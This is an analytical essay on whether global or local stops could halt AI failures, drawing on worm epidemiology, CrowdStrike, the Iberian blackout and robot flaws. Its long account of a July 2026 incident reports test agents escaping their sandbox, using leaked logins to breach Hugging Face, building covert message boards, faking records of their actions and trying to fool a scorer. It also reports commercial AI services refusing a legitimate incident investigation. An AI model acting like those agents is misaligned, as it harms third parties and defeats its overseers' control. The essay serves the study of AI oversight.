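A switch can also cause harm when its rightful holder uses it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing access to a model could disrupt work built around it overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are more exposed because they probably depend on the same few models. Both men work for security vendors, but the June order did take two models away from every customer.

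Supporters reply that models go offline for ordinary reasons too, so businesses need fallbacks anyway. They can also propose milder measures than a shutdown, such as slowing a system down or suspending one kind of use. But officials can target a measure narrowly only if they know which use is dangerous, and a global stop was attractive partly because nobody would have to sort faulty copies from healthy ones.

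In *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), a group of lawyers and technologists argue that a kill switch would bring new risks to critical infrastructure without fixing the problem its supporters worry about. They want regulators to focus on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. These measures could prevent many failures and make others less harmful. But in the essay's opening scenario, an AI has disabled air traffic control and locked its operators out of its servers. By then it is too late for testing, and the operators need a stop that the AI can't disable.

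### The legal minimum

Thierer also fears that a mandatory switch would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies would meet the government's requirement and stop there, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. The article in Reason compares AI with commercial drones, arguing that American regulators held drones back with years of approvals while China came to dominate the market. This comparison supports the separate worry that regulation slows adoption, but it does not show that drone companies became less careful once they had met the rules.

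Thierer's fear would be more serious if companies were already competing to build better stops. They are building some, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But Perez found no provision in the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for halting a model already in use. A legal minimum would therefore improve on what these companies have promised in writing, even if some of them did only what it required.

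Thierer adds that "American law does not govern Chinese systems", so a US requirement could put American developers at a disadvantage. According to TechRadar, the British government rejected a kill-switch amendment to its cybersecurity bill, saying that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. Supporters of a worldwide stop see these limits of national law as a reason to seek an international agreement rather than drop the idea.

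### Five questions that divide the positions

1. **How fast do flaws spread compared with how fast people respond?** If a flaw takes days to do serious harm, operators can stop their own copies in turn. If it takes minutes, even a global stop may come too late unless it is automatic.
2. **Do AI agents and robots fail together?** A global stop is most useful when the same fault affects many copies at once. If copies fail at different times and for different reasons, local stops can deal with them.
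3. **What does gradual release catch?** Supporters of local stops need it to reveal most dangerous flaws while few machines have them. It gives less protection against a flaw that appears only at full scale or when an attacker triggers it.
4. **Is stopping safe?** The more harm a halt does, the stronger the case for stopping only the copies known to be faulty.
5. **Could one stop reach everything, and would the right people order it for good reasons?** A stop that misses the dangerous copies imposes its costs without removing the danger, and one that reaches every copy is also the most harmful to misuse.

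## How fast flaws spread compared with how fast people respond

How long people have to stop a flaw depends on how it gets from one machine to the next. There are four main ways:

- In copying, each affected machine passes the trouble on to others. The number grows slowly at first and then very quickly, so most of the time for acting comes while there is little to notice.
- In a central push, a supplier sends the flaw to all its customers' machines, usually in an update. A stop can save only the machines that have not yet received it.
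- In a cascade, each failure puts more strain on the parts that still work, until they fail too. The time available depends on how much extra strain those parts can take.
- A dormant flaw is present in every copy but does nothing until a date or an unusual input sets it off. People may have years to find it, and then no time at all.

### How a worm grows

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. The worm Slammer, also called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, though Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. It was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph, so each copy fit in a single packet of data. Each infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

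*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing airlines to cancel flights and cash machines to fail.

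The year before, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, had described how such a worm grows, using an equation that epidemiologists use for infections. Let *N* be the number of vulnerable machines and *i* the share of them that the worm has reached. *K* is the number of victims that one infected machine finds per minute or per hour at the start. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts land on machines that already have it, so each copy finds only *K*(1 − *i*) new victims. The infected share therefore grows at the rate

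di/dt = K × i × (1 − i)

and, starting from one infected machine,

i(t) = 1 / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−Kt)).

This is the logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off as the worm runs out of machines to infect. It reaches one half at *t* = ln(*N* − 1)/*K*. Early on, the number of infected machines doubles every *d* = ln 2/*K*, or about 0.69/*K*.

With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds and 75,000 machines to infect, Slammer would have reached half of them in about 2.3 minutes. The number of machines makes little difference to this time. Ten times as many would have delayed the halfway point by only 28 seconds, if *K* had stayed the same.

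The published inputs for Slammer do not quite agree. Moore and colleagues also estimated that each infected machine found about seven victims a minute, which they treated as equivalent to infections doubling every 8.5 seconds. But 8.5 seconds is roughly the time one machine took to find one victim (60 ÷ 7). New victims start searching at once, so at seven victims a minute, infections in the model double every 5.9 seconds and reach the halfway point at 1.6 minutes.

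The scanning rate gives a third estimate. Each infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average, out of about 4.3 billion possible addresses, 75,000 of which were targets. At that rate, the number of infected machines doubles about every 10 seconds at first, and half the targets are infected after 2.7 minutes. In all three estimates, people have less than three minutes to respond before half the targets are infected.

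The curve matched the measurements very well only at first. In the model, Slammer reaches 90% of its targets after 2 minutes and 45 seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that after about three minutes the copies were sending more than 55 million probes a second and had filled many of the network lines they needed. Growth then slowed. Nobody observed the halfway point directly, because errors in the worm's random-number generator kept many copies away from the addresses researchers were watching. Their best recording also stopped after 2 minutes and 40 seconds.

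### A worm that took hours

Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web servers in July 2001, was much slower. Its first version never infected many machines because every copy tried the same list of addresses, so new copies mostly contacted machines that earlier ones had already tried. A second version, in which each copy tried different addresses, appeared at about 10:00 UTC on July 19. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, counted 359,104 infected machines in about 13 hours.

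Moore and colleagues give Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes. With 360,000 machines, the model reaches the halfway point after 11.4 hours, at about 21:20 UTC. The real worm reached it sooner. Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to traffic at one site and found *K* = 1.8 per hour, with the halfway point at about 17:00. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, gives a separate fit with *K* = 1.6 and a halfway point of 16:00.

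As with Slammer, the published doubling time looks like the time one machine took to find one victim, since 60 minutes ÷ 1.6 is 37.5 minutes. The two fitted values of *K* imply that the worm doubled every 23 to 26 minutes. The model also leaves out that day's repairs and disconnections, and differences in how fast copies of the worm searched.

*K* rises with the number of vulnerable machines, because a random search finds them more easily when there are more. When Code Red returned on August 1, Staniford and colleagues measured a *K* of only 0.7. They concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in the meantime. That estimate is rough, since Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, more than three-quarters of the July total. But the slower growth shows that fixing some machines also gives the owners of the others more time.

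### What a delay costs

While a flaw is still spreading exponentially, waiting for a time *T* before halting it multiplies the number of affected machines by 2^(T/d). The accumulated damage grows by about the same factor if each machine does harm at a steady rate. Suppose that someone notices a problem and spends 30 minutes checking that it is real:

| Doubling time | Growth during a 30-minute check |
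|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (Slammer) | 212 doublings in theory, so the flaw has already reached every vulnerable machine |
| 1 minute | About a billion times |
| 5 minutes | 64 times |
| 23 minutes (Code Red, from the fitted curve) | 2.5 times |
| 37 minutes (Code Red, as published) | 1.75 times |
| 1 day | 1.01 times |

The formula no longer applies once the flaw has reached a large share of the machines, because the number cannot exceed *N*.

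If the ten thousand firms' payment agents exchanged messages, a faulty agent could pass its mistake to the agents it dealt with. If the number of faulty agents doubled every five minutes and a 30-minute check began when there were ten, there would be 640 when the check ended. Cutting the check to 15 minutes would reduce that to 80. If the number doubled only once a day, the firms could check for several hours while few more agents became faulty, and a mistaken shutdown might do more harm than the delay.

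Slowing the spread also gains time. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues) discusses a proposal to limit how often each computer may contact machines it has not contacted before. If every computer had such a limit, a worm might spread up to ten times more slowly, with little effect on most legitimate traffic. But the growth would still be exponential. Slammer would have doubled every 85 seconds and reached half its targets in about 23 minutes, before the 30-minute check ended.

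### How fast containment has to be

*Internet Quarantine* (2003) examined how quickly any defence against an internet worm would have to act. The reaction time included detecting the worm, telling every participant and putting the block into effect. The researchers simulated worms resembling Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each copy trying ten addresses a second. Because some worms spread faster than average through early chance infections, the researchers ran each simulation at least 100 times and required the defence to work in 95% of runs. They called a defence completely effective if it kept the worm to 1% of the vulnerable machines for 24 hours. They chose 24 hours because Code Red had shown that system administrators could not routinely step in sooner.

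They tested two ways to block the worm. Address blacklisting, in which everyone refuses traffic from machines identified as infected, had to begin within 20 minutes of each infection. Content filtering, in which everyone refuses traffic containing the worm from any source, could begin up to two hours after the outbreak started.

The limit is 20 minutes because a copy of the worm trying ten addresses a second takes about that long on average to find a victim. A defence that blocks each copy sooner usually prevents it from infecting anyone. If the defence is slower, new copies appear faster than it can block them. Content filtering allows more time because one description of the worm is enough to block every copy.

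Companies face a similar choice with AI agents. They can revoke each misbehaving agent's access, much like blacklisting, or block the faulty action in every agent, much like filtering. Blocking the action works against a shared flaw only if someone can describe the flaw precisely enough to recognise it. Moore and colleagues note that a worm that keeps changing its form could require a separate description for each copy, which would make filtering no better than blacklisting.

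Faster worms left much less time to respond. If each copy tried 100 addresses a second, blacklisting had to begin within 3 minutes and filtering within 18 to keep the worm to 10% of the machines. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering had to begin within 2 minutes. In the study's model, a worm this fast doubles about every 8 seconds, almost exactly the rate measured for Slammer, which spread before the study was published.

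These limits assume that every network takes part. Using a map of the real internet, the researchers found that a worm like Code Red might still reach more than a quarter of the machines even if three-quarters of customer networks installed filters within two hours. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because most traffic passes through those companies. But against a worm trying 100 addresses a second, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18%, however fast they reacted. The worm spread through the 0.3% of paths between networks that had no filter.

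The simulations therefore support part of the case for a global stop, because a few large gaps in coverage could make a fast response fail. They also support part of the case against one, because a hundred well-placed companies did better than several thousand others and only had to block the worm's traffic, without switching off any computers.

Network operators responded to Slammer under favourable conditions. Its traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few essential services needed, so they could block it safely, and many did so within an hour. Moore and colleagues concluded that the blocking reduced the load on networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was infected by then. They argued that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

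### A central push: CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent out a small file meant to help the software recognise a new kind of attack. The file made the software read memory outside the area set aside for it, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. This was fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

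CrowdStrike's own analysis traced the crash to a mismatch in its software. The program supplied only 20 pieces of information, but the new file, which CrowdStrike pushed out centrally, needed a 21st. The mismatch had been on customers' computers since February and had done no harm because earlier files had never used the 21st.

A delay does less harm when a flaw is sent out from a central source than when it copies itself quickly from machine to machine, because the affected machines do not pass it on. If computers had collected the file at a steady rate, withdrawing it in half the time would have spared half of those affected, but fewer if most had collected it in the first few minutes.

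CrowdStrike withdrew the file in a little over an hour, but that didn't repair the computers that already had it. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could receive a correction, so someone had to start them in a special mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a recovery key. CrowdStrike said that about 97% of its Windows installations were running again by July 25 and about 99% by July 29, ten days after the file went out.

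CrowdStrike already had much of what supporters of a global stop want. It controlled the source of the problem, needed nobody's permission to act and could halt distribution of the file everywhere at once. An outside authority could have added little, because the affected computers had stopped working and someone had to restart them.

The update system was also fast for a reason. In 2003, Moore and colleagues wrote that designing and testing a fix usually took days, far too long to affect a worm that was already spreading. They also thought there wasn't enough trust for a central authority to install fixes automatically at hundreds of thousands of organisations. Security companies now send some protections to their customers within minutes, and a mistake in one of these updates spreads just as fast.

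### A cascade: the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout on the European grid in over 20 years.

The cause was excessive voltage. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between power lines and equipment without doing useful work. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. They also disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to prevent damage. A disconnected generator no longer absorbs reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more generators disconnect.

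ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the sequence to the second:

- At 12:32:57, wind and solar plants supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada.
- At 12:33:16, plants supplying another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz.
- At 12:33:17, a further 928 megawatts disconnected in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres.
- At 12:33:19, the grids of Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe.
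- At 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnected.

Two seconds later, the last connection to France failed and the whole Iberian system collapsed, according to an official report quoted by the trade publication Enlit. This was 26 seconds after the disconnection in Granada.

Both countries had automatic defences that cut off some customers when the grid is short of power. They worked as designed but could not prevent the collapse, because cutting off customers does not bring excessive voltage down. Spain also had shunt reactors, which lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, but staff had to switch them on by hand. About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

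The first significant voltage swings came at 10:30, two hours before the final half-minute. Spanish and French operators later calmed a different problem, a series of oscillations in the grid. Their measures also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low during the oscillations, and did not reconnect them all.

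This fits both of Perrow's conditions. A sensible response to one problem contributed to another, and once the generators began to disconnect, there was almost no slack. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators would disconnect. The investigators found no single cause. Other factors included many renewable plants not adjusting their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional generators not controlling voltage as well as the rules required.

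The blackout complicates both sides of the debate about stops. Local stops, each protecting one plant, together helped bring down the grid. But the grid also disconnected from France automatically, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. A person with authority over the whole grid could not have given a useful order in 26 seconds, though someone with better information about the voltage might have done so during the two hours before.

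The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, and engineers restored power in 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The panel took almost eleven months to publish its final account of the causes, but operators could bring the grid back in sections without a full explanation. Similarly, rolling back a faulty AI system to an older version could restore it before anyone understands the fault, provided that the older version does not have the same fault.

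### Flaws that wait

On the last day of 2008, Microsoft Zune music players of one model froze because their clock software could not handle the 366th day of a leap year. Every player had left the factory with the flaw, so players froze on the same day without it having to spread from one to another.

People can fix a flaw in advance if they know the date that will trigger it. If the trigger depends on local time, the first failures also give some warning. In January, a machine in Auckland reaches midnight thirteen hours before one in London. An unusual input that triggers a flaw is harder to foresee, and on a network it can arrive everywhere within seconds. The Google Cloud outage of June 2025 began when an input reached code that had not run before.

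Code Red shows how well a date can coordinate machines that have no common operator. Its author programmed each copy to stop spreading on the 20th of the month and start attacking the White House website instead. Moore and Shannon saw most of the infected machines stop searching for new victims in the hour before midnight UTC. This was close to a global stop of the worm's spread, and nobody had to send a command.

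But some computers had the wrong date, and Staniford and colleagues write that these kept the worm active until the beginning of August, when the date allowed it to spread again. By the end of August 1, hundreds of thousands of addresses were infected. A stop that misses a few copies may therefore work only temporarily if those copies can spread. If each copy of a faulty agent works alone, the missed copies remain a small problem.

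Attackers can also make a self-copying flaw go dormant. Moore and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated version of Slammer could have stopped searching once it had infected every vulnerable machine. After ten minutes of traffic, it would have been dormant on more than 75,000 computers, ready to do harm later. People would have had plenty of time to respond, but few signs that they needed to. Moore and colleagues thought it would have taken hours or days to identify the attack, and that many of the infected machines might never have been found.

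People often don't fix waiting flaws even when they have the chance. The fast version of Code Red appeared 23 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it exploited. Moore and colleagues report that even after the outbreak, it took sixteen days for most of the machines to get the fix, and thousands still lacked it six weeks later.

### The times compared

| Case | Time to spread | Noticing | Halt | Recovery |
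|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | Over 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes | Within an hour at many sites | Filters came too late to limit the spread | No overall figure from the investigators |
| Code Red, 2001 | Half in six or seven hours, about 359,000 machines within 14 hours | The same day | The worm's own date limit, after about 14 hours | Sixteen days for most machines to get the fix |
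| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million machines within 78 minutes | Within the same 78 minutes | Withdrawal of the file after 78 minutes | About ten days for 99% of installations |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | 26 seconds from the first major disconnection | Voltage swings from 10:30, two hours before | None within Spain and Portugal | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |

Like the incident database that Perez used, the table leaves out faults that someone stopped in time, so it is better evidence of how fast failures can be than of how fast they usually are.

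A global stop ordered by people would have been too slow for Slammer and for the final seconds of the Iberian blackout. In the CrowdStrike outage, the company could already stop the file at its source. Code Red is the best case for a global stop, because it spread slowly enough for people to decide on a response within two hours but too fast for hundreds of thousands of owners to act separately.

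The same model can show how slowly a flaw must spread for an order to arrive in time. Suppose a flaw starts in one of ten thousand agents and spreads by copying. It reaches half of them in a little over 13 doubling times. If officials need a day to notice the flaw, confirm it and get an order carried out, they will act before the halfway point only if the doubling time is more than 1.8 hours. If they need three days, as aviation regulators did with the 737 MAX after its second crash, it must be more than 5.4 hours. With a million agents, these limits fall only to about 1.2 and 3.6 hours. If the flaw is instead pushed out centrally, all the agents could have it before officials first meet.

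## Whether AI agents and robots fail together

The Slammer worm spread in minutes because 75,000 computers ran the same faulty program and any of them could send data to any other. A failure needs both a shared flaw and a connection to spread this way, and AI agents and robots may have only one of them. Ten thousand copies of an agent can share a flaw without ever being in contact. Agents can also exchange messages all day without passing on a mistake if the agents that receive it are not vulnerable to it.

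### What the copies share

Copies of the same agent share a base model, so a request that misleads one will often mislead the rest. But the copies vary more than the databases vulnerable to the Slammer worm, which all reacted to it in the same way. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and each copy works from different instructions and documents.

Agents built on different models may still run on the same cloud service. If that service fails, they all stop at once, which is disruptive but usually less dangerous than all of them doing the wrong thing. An update channel is riskier because a supplier can use it to change how every copy behaves.

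Shared components are easier to overlook. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI kept its agents in separate closed environments. But the agents all fetched software from the same internal store, and until early July OpenAI had given them the same login for it.

### Different models, similar mistakes

A business might buy models from several companies to avoid shared flaws. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a public ranking run by Stanford, and the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a ranking hosted by Hugging Face. They left out correct answers because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right.

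Each Helm question had three wrong answers, so two models that both answered wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. The actual models agreed 60% of the time on average. Most questions in the Hugging Face set had nine wrong answers, which puts chance agreement at about 13%, but the models agreed 42% of the time. Nearly every pair of models in both sets agreed more often than chance would predict.

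On Helm, two models from the same company agreed only 2 percentage points more often, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often. In the Hugging Face set, the increases were 7 points for sharing a company and about 5 for accuracy. Firms that each pick the best model they can find may therefore end up with models that make similar mistakes, even if they pick different suppliers.

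Customers may also find it hard to tell which products are alike. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

This weakens the common safeguard of having several models check one another. Suppose a firm asks three models a question with four possible answers and accepts the majority answer. If two of them are wrong, they will give the same wrong answer and outvote the third about three times in five at the average Helm rate, compared with one time in three if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when one model graded others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

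The 60% figure probably overstates how alike the models are. People who get a question wrong also tend to choose the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and the study did not compare models with people. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the figure, because two accurate models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error. This might explain part of the effect of accuracy. Kim and colleagues do cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

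In a third test, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and firms judging independently would have rejected them too. But a good applicant whom one model underrates is less likely to find a firm that disagrees.

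None of these tests had a model take an action, and the study does not measure how often agents would do something harmful at the same time. It does suggest that a shared flaw may extend beyond the copies of one company's model. That would strengthen the case for a class-wide stop, but it would also make it harder to say which systems belonged to the class.

### Mistakes that agents pass on

In the 2024 simulation *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues had up to one million agents, all copies of one image-reading model, chat in random pairs. They gave one agent a doctored image that made it behave harmfully and share the image. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly every agent had the image and was behaving harmfully.

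The simulation was close to a worst case because any agent could end up talking to any other and all of them ran on the same model, so an image that worked on one worked on all. Gu and colleagues also showed that such an infection dies out if agents recover fast enough relative to how fast they pass it on, but they left open how to build a defence that achieves this.

The July 2026 incident provides newer measurements, from agents that nobody had set up to infect one another. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The two models in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

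### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 that traces the events back to May:

- **May 12:** An agent that needed a missing file left a note in the software store, asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and began leaving their own.
- **May 26:** Agents used the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the messages and cases of forbidden internet access.
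- **June 26:** Agents gained administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **July 4:** The agents' traffic knocked the store offline. OpenAI then discovered the break-in and rebuilt the store. It resumed its cyber tests on July 7.
- **July 8:** Agents reached the internet again and set up new message boards in the store.
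- **July 10:** An agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and shared them with the others.
- **July 11:** Agents obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC and were running their own commands there by 16:07. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines.
- **July 13:** Hugging Face cut the agents off.
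- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- **July 19:** A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in its own systems.
- **July 20:** OpenAI compared its findings with Hugging Face's and concluded that its agents were probably responsible.
- **July 21:** OpenAI disclosed this publicly.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". All the agents ran on its own systems, so it needed no outside authority to stop them in June, and a global stop would have added nothing. OpenAI had not decided that the situation was serious enough to stop them.

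Staff did not begin halting the tests until about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 of the passwords, keys and other secrets that OpenAI kept in a cloud service. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down everything using that family of research models, but it found and shut down one more version on July 29. It has since drawn up an emergency procedure for pausing tests.

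### Who stopped the attack

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it. The company closed the weaknesses the attackers had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The outside investigation complicates this account. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that a large share of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, including all eleven that they had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect that something outside the agents shut them down.

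The attack had therefore lost much of its strength before Hugging Face cut it off. This makes the episode weaker evidence that local stops work, because the same defences might not have held if all of the agents had kept going for several more days.

Hugging Face's defenders also encountered a shared failure when the commercial AI services they tried first refused to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The services' safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Having a different kind of model available helped in this case. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

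### How the attack spread among the agents

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

In the three hours after the first message, 53 agents posted on the board. That is equivalent to doubling about every 31 minutes, within the range of the estimates for Code Red. Over the next three hours, the number rose only to 76, a doubling time of nearly six hours. Many more agents joined after OpenAI launched new groups on July 10 and 11. The spread therefore depended partly on how many agents OpenAI was starting, and a pause in new launches would have slowed it.

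Once agents were on the board, the attack spread among them faster than anything else did:

| What spread | How far it spread | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the attack on Hugging Face | From about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the board | Within about half a day |
| Personal mailboxes for messages | More than 19,000 messages by July 13 | The first mailbox got no messages, and other agents began copying a second one about eight hours after it appeared |
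| Faking the recorded results of their own actions | About 7% of the agents studied | Over several days |
| Signing messages to prove who sent them | At least 19 agents | Within a day |

The figure of over 90% comes from 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. In their recorded reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong thread about the investigation.

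Messages cannot explain everything the agents had in common. OpenAI erased the old messages when it rebuilt the store on July 6, yet agents were using new boards by July 8. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Agents also understood very terse messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models. Wiping the store did not remove their tendency to build new channels, and OpenAI later found that some training had rewarded its models for using improvised channels of this kind.

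About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on the research model may have been more likely to join, or OpenAI may just have been running more of them. The public version of the investigators' report does not give enough detail to tell which, because OpenAI removed some of the figures.

On July 19, agents running on a third internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Halting every copy of the first two models would not have prevented this unless someone had also removed the keys and code.

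### A mistake that nobody corrected

The agents attacked Hugging Face largely because of a shared mistake. ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program in a particular way and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. Within hours of starting the board, agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking in.

However, the agents assumed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained this way. They spent days trying to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

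The agents had taken the mistaken idea from a published paper about the test, and they repeated it to one another on the board. Although there were a thousand agents, they had few independent opinions that could have exposed the error, because they were reading the same paper with nearly the same model.

Wijk and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they investigated the attack. The records were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although it was one of the two models involved. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

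The findings also call for caution because OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their main counts are probably sound, because they traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Their account of why the agents acted depends more on GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation.

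### Robots

Robots can share a flaw in the same way, and some can also spread an attack to one another. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up system of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, all made by the Chinese company Unitree. Someone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then automatically take over other vulnerable Unitree robots nearby. Later that month, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

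This was what Schneier calls a class break, because one method worked on every robot of the affected models. The researchers showed that the flaw could spread from robot to robot but reported no outbreak.

Distance would slow a robot worm, because an infected Unitree robot could reach only the robots around it, whereas Slammer could try any address on the internet. If each infected robot came near one new vulnerable robot a day, the number infected would double about every 17 hours at first, and owners would have time to act. In a warehouse where each robot could take over another every minute, the number would double in about 42 seconds, but the outbreak would stay in the warehouse unless an infected robot left. Switching off the robots in one building may therefore be enough to stop it. Distance would not limit the spread of a flaw in the servers that send commands or updates to a fleet.

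A flaw shared by a whole fleet can also cause failures gradually. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the driving software in more than 1,200 robotaxis because the cars could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. The known collisions were at low speed and had happened one at a time since 2022. Every car running the software had the flaw, but a car failed only when it encountered a barrier that the software handled badly. Waymo could fix the software without halting the whole fleet. An event that affects many cars at once, such as the power cuts that have stalled robotaxis, leaves less time to respond.

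### What keeps failures apart

The agents in the July incident also needed a trigger. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of them, and the 1,200 on the board would be only 6% if it launched 20,000. OpenAI used 898 ExploitGym tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents with a task they could solve had less reason to look for help. Businesses give their agents a wide variety of work, so those agents are less likely to all face the same obstacle at once.

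After the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions it gives customers, and found that the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. But the result suggests that the same model can be much more dangerous in one setting than in another, which is a reason to stop only the copies running in the dangerous one.

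*Agent Smith* was a simulation, and the July incident began in a test with reduced safeguards, so neither shows a failure spreading among agents that businesses were using for ordinary work. However, similar behaviour has appeared outside that test. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues say that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

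A hundredfold reduction in attempts per agent also protects less as the number of agents grows, because a company that runs a hundred times as many copies would expect about as many attempts as before. If those copies can reach one another, a few attempts may be enough, since the main board in July began with one agent asking for help.

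## What staged rollouts and circuit breakers catch and what they miss

A shared flaw does the most harm when every copy has it before anyone has seen it fail. A staged rollout, which starts with a few machines, reduces that risk. Suppose a company has new software for its 10,000 delivery robots. It would take these steps:

1. It installs the new version on a canary group of 100 robots that resemble the rest of the fleet. Robots that work only on dry, flat pavements would not reveal a fault that appears on icy hills.
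2. It waits, perhaps for a day, so that the robots meet a normal range of work.
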